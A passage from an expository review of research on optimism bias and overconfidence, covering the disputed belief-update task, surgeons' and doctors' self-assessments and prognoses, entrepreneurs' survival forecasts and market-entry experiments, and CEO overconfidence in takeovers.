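Sorting the trials correctly solves only part of the problem. For example, a woman might have good locks that halve her odds of burglary (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). She knows exactly how much her locks reduce her odds, but not how common burglary is. In one version of the example she thinks the average risk is 60%, and in the other 20%. In both, she then learns that it is 40%.

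| Average risk she assumed | Her first estimate for herself | Her correct second estimate | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 25% | 18 points |
| 20% | 11% | 25% | 14 points |

Her assumption about the average was wrong by 20 points each time, and she corrected it perfectly. Yet she changed her own estimate more after the good news. The task would make her look even more biased because it measures her error from her own first estimate. By that measure, she was off by three points before the good news and 29 points before the bad news.

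She is also right to settle on an estimate of 25% when the base rate is 40%, so a personal estimate below the base rate isn't always a mistake.

If the woman had a risk factor that doubled her odds, the asymmetry would reverse, and if she were exactly average, she would move 20 points either way. The strength of this objection therefore depends on how participants think they differ from the average person. Shah and colleagues simulated 52 rational people, nearly all of whom had lower odds than average. Their odds were a mean of 0.70 times the average person's. Garrett and Sharot calculated the same ratio from one of their earlier experiments and got a mean of 1.12, not significantly different from 1. Another group's data gave 1.55.

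Those means can mislead, because a few people with high ratios can pull the mean above 1 even if most people think they are safer than average. Halving the odds and doubling them are equal and opposite changes, but the average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25. Garrett and Sharot have a better argument, which doesn't depend on the mean. They compared each person's actual updates with the rational ones and found that 32 participants fell further short of the rational standard after bad news than after good. They also cite two earlier studies in which the asymmetry remained when researchers sorted the trials by participants' estimates of the average risk.

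Shah and colleagues and Garrett and Sharot also disagree about pleasant events. An optimist should change an estimate more after learning that a pleasant event is likelier than expected than after learning that it is less likely. Shah and colleagues found the reverse, which suggests that people change their estimates more when they learn that any event, pleasant or not, is rarer than they thought. Garrett and Sharot attribute this result to the choice of events. Most of the base rates were low, so first estimates could be too high by much more than they could be too low, and larger errors leave room for larger updates. When they simulated 1,000 experiments in which people answered at random, the low base rates produced a false asymmetry every time. Base rates centred on the middle of the scale produced one in 5% of experiments, the rate expected by chance.

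They then ran a new experiment on everyday events in the coming month, using base rates centred on 50% from a survey of 227 people. Participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news, for both pleasant and unpleasant events. Rarity is hard to use as an explanation for this result, because good news meant a figure higher than the participant's estimate for pleasant events and lower for unpleasant ones.

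### Events that nobody hopes for or fears

If hope causes the asymmetry, it should disappear for events that people don't care about. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Optimism where there is none*. In three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total, they still found asymmetric updating for neutral events. The results also varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways the team could not interpret. They concluded that the task is flawed.

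Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, replied that Burton's data did not really show the asymmetry. They looked at four further measures across those three experiments and a fourth experiment with 200 people. On three of the measures, the asymmetry was statistically significant only in the first experiment, and it narrowly missed significance when they combined all four experiments. The fourth measure, the difference between people's actual and rational updates, showed a significant asymmetry in three of the four experiments and in the combined data, though Garrett and Sharot call two of those results marginal. These figures look more like weak evidence for a small asymmetry than evidence of none.

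They also ran their own experiment with 100 people and 39 mundane events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. They analyzed only the events that each participant rated as neutral, about 19 per person, and found no asymmetry with any method they tried. They did not preregister the study. They also changed the events and the response scale to remove what they considered faults in Burton's design, so the result mainly suggests that a balanced version of the task doesn't create an asymmetry by itself. Burton's version may still have created one.

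The critics have established that unbiased people can appear to update optimistically, and Garrett and Sharot accept that misclassified trials and lopsided base rates can produce misleading results. The two camps still disagree about whether the asymmetry remains when researchers correct all these problems at once. Garrett and Sharot have evidence that it does, but much of it comes from small samples or their own laboratory. Shah and colleagues argued that no existing test was sound enough to settle the question. The two camps could agree on a design and an analysis in advance, then test pleasant, unpleasant and neutral events in one large sample.

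### What has changed people's estimates

People seem to give more modest answers when they expect someone to check them. Miles and Scaife describe a 1997 experiment by McKenna and Myers in which drivers rated their skills, such as judging stopping distances, less optimistically after hearing that they would be tested on them. The drivers may have thought harder about their ability or just wanted to avoid embarrassment.

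*Reducing optimism bias in the driver's seat* (Cutello, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) compared two brief interventions among 128 university students. One group received an unambiguous definition of good driving, which made it harder to choose a flattering standard. Another took a hazard perception test, which measures how well people spot developing dangers on the road. A third group served as a control. Both interventions reduced optimism, and the hazard test had the stronger effect. The size of each effect depended on the students' appetite for thrills and their history of risky driving. However, a good driver who loses confidence may rate themselves less accurately than before.

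Messages about other people have had less predictable effects. In the first of three Polish experiments in *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias*, people rated their own and a friend's chance of catching COVID-19 on an 11-point scale. Those who had read nothing rated their own risk at 5.65 and the friend's at 6.22. After an article about people following health advice, the ratings were 5.99 and 6.08, and the gap was no longer significant. After an article about people ignoring the advice, they were 5.44 and 6.21. This makes sense if people feel safer because they think others are careless.

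In the second experiment, which used videos of café customers, the pattern reversed, and the gap disappeared among people who watched customers ignore the rules. The third experiment used both articles and videos and produced the same contradictory results. Beliefs about careless strangers could explain the results for the articles but not the videos, so a health agency could not safely assume that a new message would work.

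The drop in optimism that often follows a bad experience may not last. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe a survey of students at a university near the center of a California earthquake. Three days after the earthquake, the students did not think they were less likely than others to be seriously injured in a natural disaster. A different group of students there, surveyed three months after the earthquake, thought they were less likely than others to be injured this way.

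Estimates may also depend on how far along a person is in making a decision. Keller and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Mindsets affect risk perception*, cite research in which people weighing up options rated themselves more at risk than people planning how to carry out a choice. The risks they rated were unrelated to the decision. If this holds for engineers, a team would get more cautious risk estimates by asking for them before committing to a design.

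### From a new estimate to new behavior

All these results concern what people say about their risk. Optimistic people tend to take fewer precautions, but this correlation doesn't show that correcting their estimates would change their behavior. Smokers who underestimate their risk of cancer are less likely to quit, according to research cited in the Polish study, but some may play down the danger because they don't intend to quit.

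Experiments provide better evidence, though some measure only intentions. In studies that Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd cite, researchers led some drivers to believe they were more likely than average to cause an accident. These drivers were more likely to say they would wear a seat belt and drive more slowly. Keller and Gollwitzer warn that changing how people perceive risk doesn't always change the risks they take.

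After a warning, an engineer could raise her estimate of the chance of failure in a given year from 1% to 3% and still launch the system on the planned day with the same safeguards. To find out whether the warning worked, a researcher would have to record whether she ordered more tests, added a safeguard or delayed the launch.

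## Surgeons' and doctors' estimates of their own results

If expertise and records correct self-assessment, surgeons' estimates of their own complication rates should be close to the audited figures. Surgeons train for years and have a lot of control over the outcome, and many work in hospitals that record what happens to their patients.

Few researchers have directly checked doctors' estimates of their own results. The closest test is *Comparing surgeon perception to publicly reported data using NSQIP* (2023), a survey at a large American trauma center. The surgeons estimated their own rates of complications, readmissions and repeat operations. The researchers compared these estimates with the hospital's data from the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP), which tracks what happens to patients in the 30 days after an operation. Of the surgeons, 87.5% underestimated their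 complication rate, 35.4% their readmission rate and 22.9% their reoperation rate.

Those percentages are consistent with a sample of just 48 surgeons, all at one hospital. They show how many surgeons guessed too low but not by how much, so a surgeon who guessed 4% when the audited rate was 5% counts the same as one who guessed zero. General optimism doesn't easily explain why so few underestimated reoperations. Perhaps a surgeon remembers taking a patient back to the operating room but never hears about an infection that another doctor treated.

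The surgeons were more accurate when they compared themselves with their department's average than when they estimated their own rates. About 58% were accurate in this comparison for complications, 76% for readmissions and 87% for reoperations. The comparison may just have been easier, since most surgeons in a department are probably near its average.

*Health professionals' perceptions about their clinical performance* (2018) reports a similar mistake among Dutch intensive care staff. They overestimated their own scores on measures of care by an average of 22.9 percentage points, and their peers' scores by 23.5. This is overestimation without overplacement, because they overrated their peers about as much as themselves.

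Some surgeons don't look at the records of their own results. Van Schie, Van Bodegom-Vos and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness of performance on outcomes after total hip and knee arthroplasty*, surveyed Dutch surgeons who replace hips and knees. An online dashboard shows each group of surgeons how often its patients need another operation on the new joint, compared with other groups. Only 55% said they knew whether their group was below average, average or above average, and nobody could check whether they were right because the survey was anonymous. A third logged in less than once a year, and 39% could not read the charts correctly. Of 20 surgeons whose groups had significantly high rates, nine had not expected this because they had never checked.

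### Predicting what will happen to one patient

Many more studies have asked surgeons to predict the outcome for a particular patient. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of surgeons' perception of postoperative outcomes* (Dilaver, Gwilym and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 27 of them, with 20,898 patients. Surgeons overestimated the risk of death in all but one of the studies that covered it. The table gives some of the results.

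| Patients | Outcome | Surgeons' prediction | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,099 heart patients, United States | Death | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| 317 heart patients, United States | Death | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| 163 emergency patients, UK | Death | 11% | 9.2% |
| 191 bowel patients, Netherlands | Leak from the join | 7.8% | 13.6% |
| 83 bowel patients, Australia | Leak from the join | 5% | 9.6% |

The last two rows are the exception that most resembles an illusion of control. After removing part of the bowel, a surgeon joins the two ends, and the join may leak. Just after operating on their own patients, the surgeons predicted about half as many leaks as occurred. Dilaver and colleagues point out that surgeons hardly ever make a join they expect to leak. A surgeon who is worried about a join can presumably redo it, which makes a low estimate afterwards reasonable, but doesn't justify expecting only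 about half the actual number of leaks.

Surgeons overestimated the overall risk of complications in three studies and underestimated it in four. They also expected too much improvement in pain and movement after operations on the spine, joints and brain. In *Preoperative Risk Stratification in Esophageal Cancer Surgery* (2023), all three surgeons underestimated the risk of complications, while a statistical model predicted about 45% more complications than occurred.

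Risk calculators usually predict deaths better than surgeons do, though surgeons' judgment still contains useful information. OR Manager's *Prognostic value of preop surgeon intuition vs ACS-NSQIP risk calculator* (2023) describes a study in which surgeons' intuition helped predict complications, but less well than the calculator. OR Manager also describes a study of 76 trainee surgeons and 76 trainee physicians, in which both groups estimated higher risks for complex patients than the calculator did. The trainee surgeons were more confident in their estimates but no more accurate.

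Surgeons can be too pessimistic about a patient's risk of death and still be too optimistic about their own record. Dilaver and colleagues mention a suggestion that surgeons prefer a patient who does better than expected to one who does worse. That preference would give them a reason to overstate a patient's risk, but not their own complication rate. The two kinds of study also asked different surgeons about different outcomes, so they can't show whether the same person makes both errors.

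### Skill, diagnosis and survival

Because a surgeon's results depend on her patients as well as her skill, some researchers have instead compared doctors' ratings of their own abilities with test results or outside observers' assessments. Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006), in *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, found 17 such studies, which made 20 comparisons. Thirteen showed little, no or an inverse relationship, and seven showed a positive one. In one of the thirteen, 93 clinicians injected a model of a knee, and the more confident ones tended to do slightly worse.

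Most of the studies were small, and only one reported that the outside assessors did not know how the doctors had rated themselves. A weak correlation between self-ratings and outside assessments means that confidence is a poor guide to which doctors are best. It does not show that doctors overrate themselves, because the correlation could be weak even if they all underrated themselves.

Davis and colleagues were most concerned that the least skilled doctors often judged themselves least accurately. Chance can create some of this pattern. A doctor who has a bad day will score low on the test and appear to have overrated herself, even if her rating matches her usual ability. *Dental Practitioners' Skill Confidence, Arousal, and Filling Quality Under Time Pressure* (2026) offers the same explanation for why most of the low-performing dentists overestimated the quality of their fillings.

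Specialists can also fail to tell their good work from their bad. *Quantifying Soft‐Surgery in Cochlear Implantation* (2026) measured how gently 30 surgeons inserted implants that restore hearing. The surgeons' ratings of their own insertions were unrelated to the measurements. Each surgeon did two insertions, and they could not identify the better one, even when their ratings of the two differed by at least three points out of ten. Surgeons who had done fewer than 50 insertions in their careers performed worse than the others, so surgeons evidently improve with practice even though they can't judge a single attempt.

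Doctors show a similar mismatch when making diagnoses. In an online experiment, 118 American general internists diagnosed written cases and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. A rating of 6.4 need not mean a 64% chance of being right. Still, if confidence barely falls when accuracy drops by about nine-tenths, doctors can't rely on it to recognize cases that are too hard for them. The more confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests.

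Doctors can be too optimistic even about outcomes they have little control over, such as how long a terminally ill patient will live. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, asked 343 doctors how long 468 patients would live after referral to a hospice program in Chicago. The doctors gave their estimates to the researchers, not the patients, so they had no need to be comforting. Only 20% of the forecasts were within about a third of the actual survival time, while 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic.

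The average forecast was 5.3 times the actual survival. Patients who died within days inflate that figure, because a forecast of 60 days for someone who lives for two is 30 times the actual survival. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (2016) reports a median forecast of 77 days and a median survival of 24, which makes the typical error closer to threefold. It also found that clinicians overestimated survival in thirteen studies and underestimated it in five.

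Doctors who described themselves as optimists were not noticeably more or less accurate than other doctors. Doctors who had known the patient longer made more errors, which Christakis and Lamont suggest may be because they were more personally invested in the outcome. However, each extra year was associated with 12% higher odds of an overly pessimistic forecast, so attachment doesn't seem to explain the optimism.

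The accuracy of doctors' estimates may depend on how the question is asked. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked cancer specialists how long 90%, 50% and 10% of patients similar to theirs would live. The specialists' estimates for 102 patients were well calibrated. These patients were relatively less ill, with a median survival of 12 months, which probably made the task easier. But the question also made the doctors think about a group of patients instead of an individual.

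### Why results teach surgeons so little

A surgeon with a true complication rate of 5% who performs 20 operations has about a 36% chance of no complications (0.95^20). She has a 38% chance of exactly one, which would match her true rate, and a 26% chance of two or more, which would put her observed rate at 10% or higher. A surgeon with a true rate of 2% would have no complications 67% of the time. A clean record is therefore less than twice as likely for the safer surgeon, so it is weak evidence of a surgeon's true rate, just as years without a crash are weak evidence of a driver's safety.

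Surgeons often do too few operations to judge their own complication rates accurately. *Which surgeon demographic factors influence postoperative complication rates after total knee arthroplasty* covers 660 surgeons at leading American hospitals, half of whom had 100 or fewer knee replacements on record. The average complication rate was 2.24%. A surgeon with that rate has a 32% chance of no complications in 50 operations and a 31% chance of at least two.

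Some harm also appears too late for an audit to count. In *NSQIP data collection up to 30 postoperative days*, Hopper, Nelson and colleagues (2024) studied 271,397 orthopedic cases and concluded that a 30-day window is long enough for only some complications. Strokes and heart attacks tend to happen soon after the operation, but an artificial joint can loosen years later.

Patients with complications may go to another hospital, and their surgeon may never find out. *Reliability of patient-reported complications following hip or knee arthroplasty procedures* compared 340 patients' reports with their surgeons' notes. Patients reported 16 readmissions, seven of which were missing from the notes. The notes contained nine that the patients had not reported, so the patients' reports were no more complete than the notes.

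Surgeons and patients may also disagree about what counts as a complication. In *Outcomes of vaginal hysterectomy for uterovaginal prolapse*, 15.7% of women described their recovery as more complicated than their surgeon did, and fewer than 2% described it as less complicated. Reported complication rates can also differ greatly depending on who does the counting. In published studies of carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a neck artery, the risk of stroke or death was 7.7% when a neurologist examined the patients afterwards and 2.3% when the study's sole author worked in a surgery department. Missed strokes may not explain the whole gap, because surgeons with good results may be keener to publish.

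A surgeon who hears about a complication may blame it on the patient. If she has ten complications in 200 operations and blames six on patients smoking or ignoring instructions, she may think of her own rate as 2%. Some of that blame may be fair, but if she keeps operating on the same kinds of patients, about 5% of them will still have complications.

It is unclear how common this is. In *Coping strategies of neurosurgeons in response to major surgical complications* (2026), 55.5% of German neurosurgeons said they felt personally responsible for a complication or death, 20.9% denied responsibility and the rest were unsure. In *The psychological burden of major surgical complications in visceral surgery* (2024), 85.4% of surgeons felt guilty. These figures are evidence against the idea that surgeons routinely blame their patients, though a surgeon can feel guilty about each complication and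 still lose track of the total.

### Audits and published death rates

Feedback can improve predictions about individual patients. In one study that Dilaver and colleagues reviewed, surgeons in New Zealand learned how their earlier predictions had turned out. After the feedback, the chance that they would give a higher risk to a patient who went on to have a complication than to one who didn't rose from 78% to 90%. A standard scoring system improved by only about two points over the same period, so the change probably didn't happen because the cases became easier to predict. But surgeons can rank their patients' risks correctly and still underestimate all of them.

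There is more evidence on results, but it is mixed. Van Schie and colleagues cite a review of 140 studies in which audit and feedback improved the desired outcome by a median of 4%, with effects ranging from a 9% decline to a 70% improvement. In England, deaths after planned bowel cancer surgery fell substantially when individual surgeons' death rates became public, according to the Royal College of Surgeons' *Response to The BMJ paper on public reporting of individual surgeons outcomes* (2018). The BMJ paper also found no evidence that surgeons had become more averse to risk. In the LSHTM press release *No evidence of 'gaming' following publication of patient death rates*, the researchers acknowledge that a study of this kind can't establish cause and effect.

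*The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (2016) includes a study of Cleveland, where deaths fell after hospitals' results became public, but no faster than in the rest of the state. It also includes a study by Dranove and colleagues, who found weak evidence that report cards on heart bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania raised average mortality by about 0.45 percentage points. All these studies measured patient outcomes. The researchers did not ask surgeons to estimate their patients' death rates before and after seeing the figures, so the studies can't show whether publication made surgeons' self-assessments more accurate.

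The main objection to publishing results is that surgeons may turn away patients who are most likely to die. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, found modest improvements in some outcomes but also evidence of this kind of avoidance. They also list a reduced willingness to adopt new techniques as a possible side effect. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, describe the same concern about doctors who open blocked heart arteries.

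Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 1% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk. On average, 2.8% of her patients will die. If she turns away 15 of the high-risk patients, the figure falls to about 1.5%, although she operates no better. Some of the patients she refused may also have needed the surgery. Adjusting for risk should remove this advantage, because the expected number of deaths falls along with the actual number. But a surgeon who sees only the raw figure could easily conclude that her technique has improved.

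## Entrepreneurs' forecasts and crowded markets

A founder's forecast is easier to check than a surgeon's, because anyone can see whether the firm is still open a few years later. Many new firms close within that time, yet people keep starting them, often with their own savings. Some economists and psychologists have concluded that founders overrate their chances.

### What 2,994 new owners expected

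*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. About 64% had started their firm, and most of the others had bought one. Half of the owners worked 60 hours a week or more. They gave the odds, out of 10, that their own business would succeed, and the odds for "any business like yours".

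| | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds out of 10 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Said 5 or more | 95% | 78% |
| Said 7 or more | 81% | 39% |
| Said 10 (certain to succeed) | 33% | 11% |

In the earlier studies that Cooper and colleagues used for comparison, 50% to 71% of businesses had closed or changed hands within about five years. Later figures are similar. Nesta's *Optimism and Entrepreneurship* reports that half of start-ups fail within four years and only about a quarter survive for ten.

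The odds of success that owners gave themselves also had little to do with how well prepared they were. Previous research had linked success to factors such as a college education, relevant experience and more initial capital. Nine such factors together accounted for only 1% of the variation in those odds.

The survey did not define success or set a time limit, so these answers may be less optimistic than they look. In one of the earlier studies, 66% of firms were still operating after two years. At a steady rate, about 81% would survive each year, so an owner who thought the question was about the coming year could reasonably have said 8.1. An owner might also consider selling the firm at a profit a success, but it counts as an exit in the survival figures.

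The owners had also already committed their money. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it, as bettors do at a racetrack. If so, the owners may have been more cautious before they started, and their later optimism can't explain why they went ahead.

The comparison with similar businesses avoids some of these problems, since an owner presumably had the same idea of success for both answers. Sixty-eight percent gave their own firm better odds and only 5% gave it worse. But 30% answered 5 out of 10 for similar businesses, by far the most common answer, and some of them may have meant that they didn't know.

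### Checking forecasts against survival

A better study would ask founders about a specific outcome by a specific date. In *Why are all new entrepreneurs better than average?* (2005), 87% of the founders of four-month-old Finnish firms expected their firms to survive for at least three years, while the actual survival rate was about 60%. The study ruled out careless answers and the wording of the question as explanations. However, if every firm had a 60% chance of surviving, all the founders could expect to survive without any of them being too optimistic. To measure over-optimism, researchers need each founder's estimate of the probability of survival.

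Hyytinen, Lahtonen and Pajarinen (2014), in *Forecasting Errors of New Venture Survival*, compared founders' survival forecasts with what happened to their firms, using data from the United States and Finland. On average, founders in both countries were too optimistic. Their forecasts also had poor resolution, meaning the forecasts barely distinguished firms that survived from those that didn't.

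Calibration and resolution are separate problems. Suppose half of a hundred new firms will survive, and every founder gives their own firm an 80% chance. The forecasts are 30 points too high on average and don't distinguish the firms that will survive from those that will fail. If the founders learn the base rate and all change their answer to 50%, their forecasts will be perfectly calibrated as a group but still won't show which firms will survive. About a quarter of the founders surveyed gave no estimate for a typical new firm, which suggests that some had never thought about the base rate.

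An earlier paper by the same team, *Entrepreneurial optimism and survival* (2012), found that a small group of founders had unbiased expectations and that founders with more education and industry experience were less optimistic. This is compatible with the 1985 survey, in which preparation made almost no difference, because the survey measured the odds founders stated, while the later work measured how far stated odds exceeded the true ones. If well-prepared and badly prepared founders all say 8 out of 10, and the well-prepared ones survive more often, they are less mistaken.

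In 2010, Gavin Cassar reported similar optimism among Americans who were trying to start a business. They overestimated the chance that it would open, and those who did open one overestimated their future sales and number of employees. Founders who had drawn up financial projections were even more optimistic about sales. Perhaps they thought mainly about their own plans, like the Marines who listed their own precautions. Ambitious founders may also be more likely to make projections.

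It is less clear that founders are optimistic about everything. *The Bright but Right View?* (Bengtsson and Ekeblom, 2014) challenges the view that entrepreneurs' optimism is a bias, using 180,814 survey responses about the national economy rather than people's own prospects. But founders have almost no influence over the national economy, so they could judge it soundly and still overestimate what they can do with their own firms.

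Comparisons between countries can't settle the matter either. *I think I can, I think I can*, a study of 18 countries, found that new firms had lower estimated chances of survival in countries where people were more confident that they had the skills to start one. Overconfident founders could produce this pattern by starting weak firms. But confidence could also lead more people to start firms, and the extra competition would lower survival even if every founder were as skilled as they believed.

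### A game with room for four

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied the problem in the laboratory, where they could control the payoffs. They had groups of players decide separately whether to enter a market with a stated capacity of two, four, six or eight. Anyone who stayed out neither won nor lost. The experimenters ranked the entrants, and those ranked within the market's capacity shared $50, with higher ranks getting more. Every other entrant lost $10. In some rounds the ranks were random, and in others they depended on a skill test that the players took later. Players also forecast how many people would enter.

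Suppose the capacity is four, with prizes of $20, $15, $10 and $5, and twelve people enter. Four of them win a total of $50 and the other eight lose $10 each, so the group loses $30, or $2.50 per person. With nine entrants, the group would break even.

Now suppose that all twelve correctly forecast how many will enter, but each thinks she has a 60% chance of finishing in the top four. The average prize is $12.50, so she expects to make:

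0.6 × $12.50 − 0.4 × $10 = $3.50

Their chances really average one in three, because there are four places for twelve people:

1/3 × $12.50 − 2/3 × $10 = −$2.50

Each of the twelve can therefore expect a profit while knowing that the average entrant will lose money. Anyone who believes her chance is above about 44% will think entering is worthwhile.

Players entered more often when their rank depended on skill than when it was random. A general taste for risk doesn't explain the difference, because the prizes and penalties were the same in both kinds of round. Cain, Moore and Haran (2013) note in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* that these players expected to make money but expected other entrants to lose it.

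Excess entry was especially common in groups whose members had volunteered after hearing that skill at trivia or sports questions would help them win. People who volunteer for a trivia contest are usually good at trivia, and Camerer and Lovallo concluded that the players had overlooked this, an error they called reference group neglect. For example, someone who knows more trivia than 75% of the public is only average in a group drawn from the top half of the public. She may judge her own knowledge correctly and still be wrong about her chances of winning. Similarly, a person who cooks better than most of her friends may forget that most people who open restaurants also cook better than most of their friends.

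Grieco and Hogarth suggest that people like an uncertain bet more when it depends on something they are good at. A player might then prefer a skill round to a random one even if she thought her chances were the same in both, so this explanation doesn't require people to overrate themselves. Their experiment supported the idea, though they also found reference group neglect.

### Crowding into easy markets

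In *What Competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) studied founders, participants in an experiment, and professionals who had considered starting a firm but hadn't. All three groups based their decisions mainly on their own competence and paid relatively little attention to how strong the competition was. Collins reports in *Overconfidence* that when the experimenters varied the difficulty, too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain this pattern, because it should lead too many people to enter every kind of market. The pattern fits the egocentrism that Kruger and Burrus found in comparisons of risk, because people forget that what is easy or hard for them is usually easy or hard for their rivals too.

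Cain and colleagues tested whether people forget their rivals. They had 160 people take an easy quiz and a hard one, then choose which to compete on. Each quiz had one prize for every 40 people. A lottery decided the winner, and competitors who ranked higher received more tickets. The prize was $90 on one quiz and $45 on the other, and for half the participants the hard quiz had the larger prize.

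Overall, 107 people chose the easy quiz, and the size of the prize made no significant difference. The table shows how much the average entrant could expect to win.

| | Chose the easy quiz | Chose the hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| $90 prize on the easy quiz | $3.21 | $3.75 |
| $90 prize on the hard quiz | $1.76 | $6.21 |

Of those who chose the easy quiz, 74 would have had better prospects in the hard one. Only 11 of the 53 who chose the hard quiz would have done better by switching.

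Participants nevertheless expected the easy quiz to be crowded. On average, they predicted that 59% of people would choose it, close to the actual 67%. In a second experiment, half of 160 new participants had to estimate other people's scores and choices before making their own decision. This made little difference, as 65% of them chose the easy quiz, compared with 64% of those who decided first. The team also let participants stay out in exchange for a 10% chance of $15, but only 15% did so.

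Cain and colleagues conclude that crowding in easy contests is due more to people believing they are better than the competition than to ignoring it. The choice of quiz depended on how people thought they ranked against others, not on whether they overestimated their own scores, and people underestimated their scores on the easy quiz. But in the first experiment, people overestimated how well they did on the easy quiz relative to others by only 0.3 questions out of ten, and only 46% of participants chose the contest that their own estimates implied was worth more. Some people apparently knew that the easy contest would be crowded but didn't work out how much the crowd would reduce their chances.

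The same researchers found a similar pattern in real industries. They asked 277 people at Carnegie Mellon University how well they understood what it takes to run a successful business in various industries. New firms were more common in the industries people thought they understood, even after the researchers accounted for barriers to entry. Entry could also lead to familiarity, since people see new restaurants open more often than new mines, and a high rate of entry isn't necessarily excessive.

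Despite these results, founders in difficult industries can be very confident. Even when most people would underrate their own ability, those who doubt themselves mostly stay out, and the few who enter may be very sure of themselves. This selection effect could make founders of technically demanding firms look overconfident even if the work itself didn't change their confidence.

### Inventors who received expert advice to stop

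Founders seldom receive an independent forecast for their own project, but the inventors Thomas Åstebro studied had paid a Canadian center to evaluate their inventions. Åstebro, Scott Jeffrey and Gordon Adomdza reported in 2007 that after experts advised inventors to stop, about a third kept spending money on the project and half kept spending time on it. More optimistic inventors spent more, as did those who had already spent more before receiving the advice.

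The advice seems to have been good. Of 411 inventions that received the lowest grade, five reached the market and none succeeded. This record slightly overstates the experts' accuracy, because some inventors gave up as a result of the grade and their inventions were never tested, but many others continued and failed.

An inventor who continues may think the experts are wrong. Or she may accept their forecast but continue because she enjoys the work or thinks a tiny chance of a fortune is worth a few more weekends. The link between continuing and optimism suggests that beliefs matter, but the link with past spending suggests that inventors are also reluctant to write off a loss.

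### Good reasons to start a firm that will probably fail

Rare but very large payoffs can make a likely failure worth risking. In 2003 Åstebro published the returns on 1,091 inventions, of which 75 reached the market. Sixty percent of those 75 lost money, but six returned more than 1,400%. Someone who had invested in all 1,091 would have earned about 11% a year, less than other high-risk investments tended to return. But a typical inventor lost money, so the gamble makes most sense for someone who especially values a small chance of a huge gain.

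The option to quit makes such gambles cheaper. Suppose a founder has a 10% chance of building a firm that earns her $300,000 after costs, and a 90% chance of failure. Each year of trying costs her $20,000, and after the first year she will know which it is. If she can quit then, she expects to gain:

0.1 × $300,000 − 0.9 × $20,000 = $12,000

If she had to keep a failing firm open for five years, she would expect to lose $60,000. A hundred founders in her position could all be right to start, even though about ninety would close within about a year. A high failure rate therefore doesn't show that founders misjudged their chances.

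Some people also accept a lower income in return for being their own boss. Barton Hamilton calculated in 2000 that Americans who had been in business for ten years had median earnings 35% below what they could have made as employees. Optimism might explain why they started, but after ten years they knew roughly what the business paid. Many of them probably stayed because they liked the independence.

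All three motives can explain why a well-informed person would start a risky firm without overestimating its chances. A founder who wants independence could put the chance of failure at 50% and go ahead anyway. The motives therefore do not explain the forecasting errors in the American and Finnish data. Those errors are the best evidence that founders are too optimistic on average, but they are probably smaller than the 1985 survey suggests, because its question was vague and the owners surveyed had already committed themselves.

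It is harder to say how many firms exist only because of this optimism. To find out, a researcher would have to give prospective founders an accurate forecast before they committed and see how many still went ahead. Åstebro's study of inventors comes closest to that test. Half of the inventors stopped work after the bad news, though some might have given up without it.

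## Chief executives' confidence in investments and takeovers

The chief executive of a large company mostly invests other people's money, while a founder often risks her own savings. Executives also tend to believe they can manage a risk once they have taken it. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, reviewed studies of how managers think about risk. The managers paid little attention to probability estimates. They sharply distinguished taking risks from gambling because they expected to improve the odds through skill, which a gambler cannot do.

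The distinction is sensible, because managers often can improve the odds. But it also gives a manager a reason to ignore the base rate of failure, because other people ran the projects that failed.

### How unbiased bidders can overpay

In *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, Roll (1986) suggested that many takeovers happen because the bidder overestimates the target company's value and trusts that estimate over the market price.

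Suppose a company is worth $100 million to any buyer, and the stock market prices it correctly. Five bidders estimate its value independently, and each is equally likely to arrive at $80, $90, $100, $110 or $120 million. Their estimates are right on average, but the highest of the five averages about $116 million. If the highest bidder pays her full estimate, she can expect to lose about $16 million. If the bidders raise their offers until only one is left, she will pay roughly the second-highest estimate, which averages about $108 million. Economists call this overpayment the winner's curse.

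A lone bidder has a similar problem because shareholders won't sell for less than the market price. She will go ahead only if her estimate is $110 or $120 million, and both are too high. A bidder who understood this would treat a high estimate as a probable mistake, and Roll calls the failure to do so hubris.

A buyer who pays more than the market price for a company can still profit. For example, if a merger would make the company worth $130 million to her, she can pay $116 million and come out ahead. To find out whether overconfidence leads to bad takeovers, researchers therefore need to measure executives' confidence independently of the takeovers.

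### Executives who keep their stock options

Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate used executives' personal finances to measure their confidence. Companies often pay executives partly in stock options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. If that price is $50 and the shares trade at $100, an executive can make $50 by using the option and selling the share. Her salary, shares and reputation already depend on the company, and she is not allowed to sell the option itself or bet against the stock. Once the gain is large enough, she should therefore take the money and invest it elsewhere. If she still holds the option, she may believe that the shares will keep rising under her leadership.

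Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, applied this idea to 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. They called executives "Longholders" if they ever kept an option until its last year, usually the tenth, and 85 of 661 executives did. For half of the options held that long, the share price was at least 253% above the fixed price. A second measure, "Holder 67", identified executives who at least twice kept an option beyond its fifth year even though the shares had risen by more than 67%.

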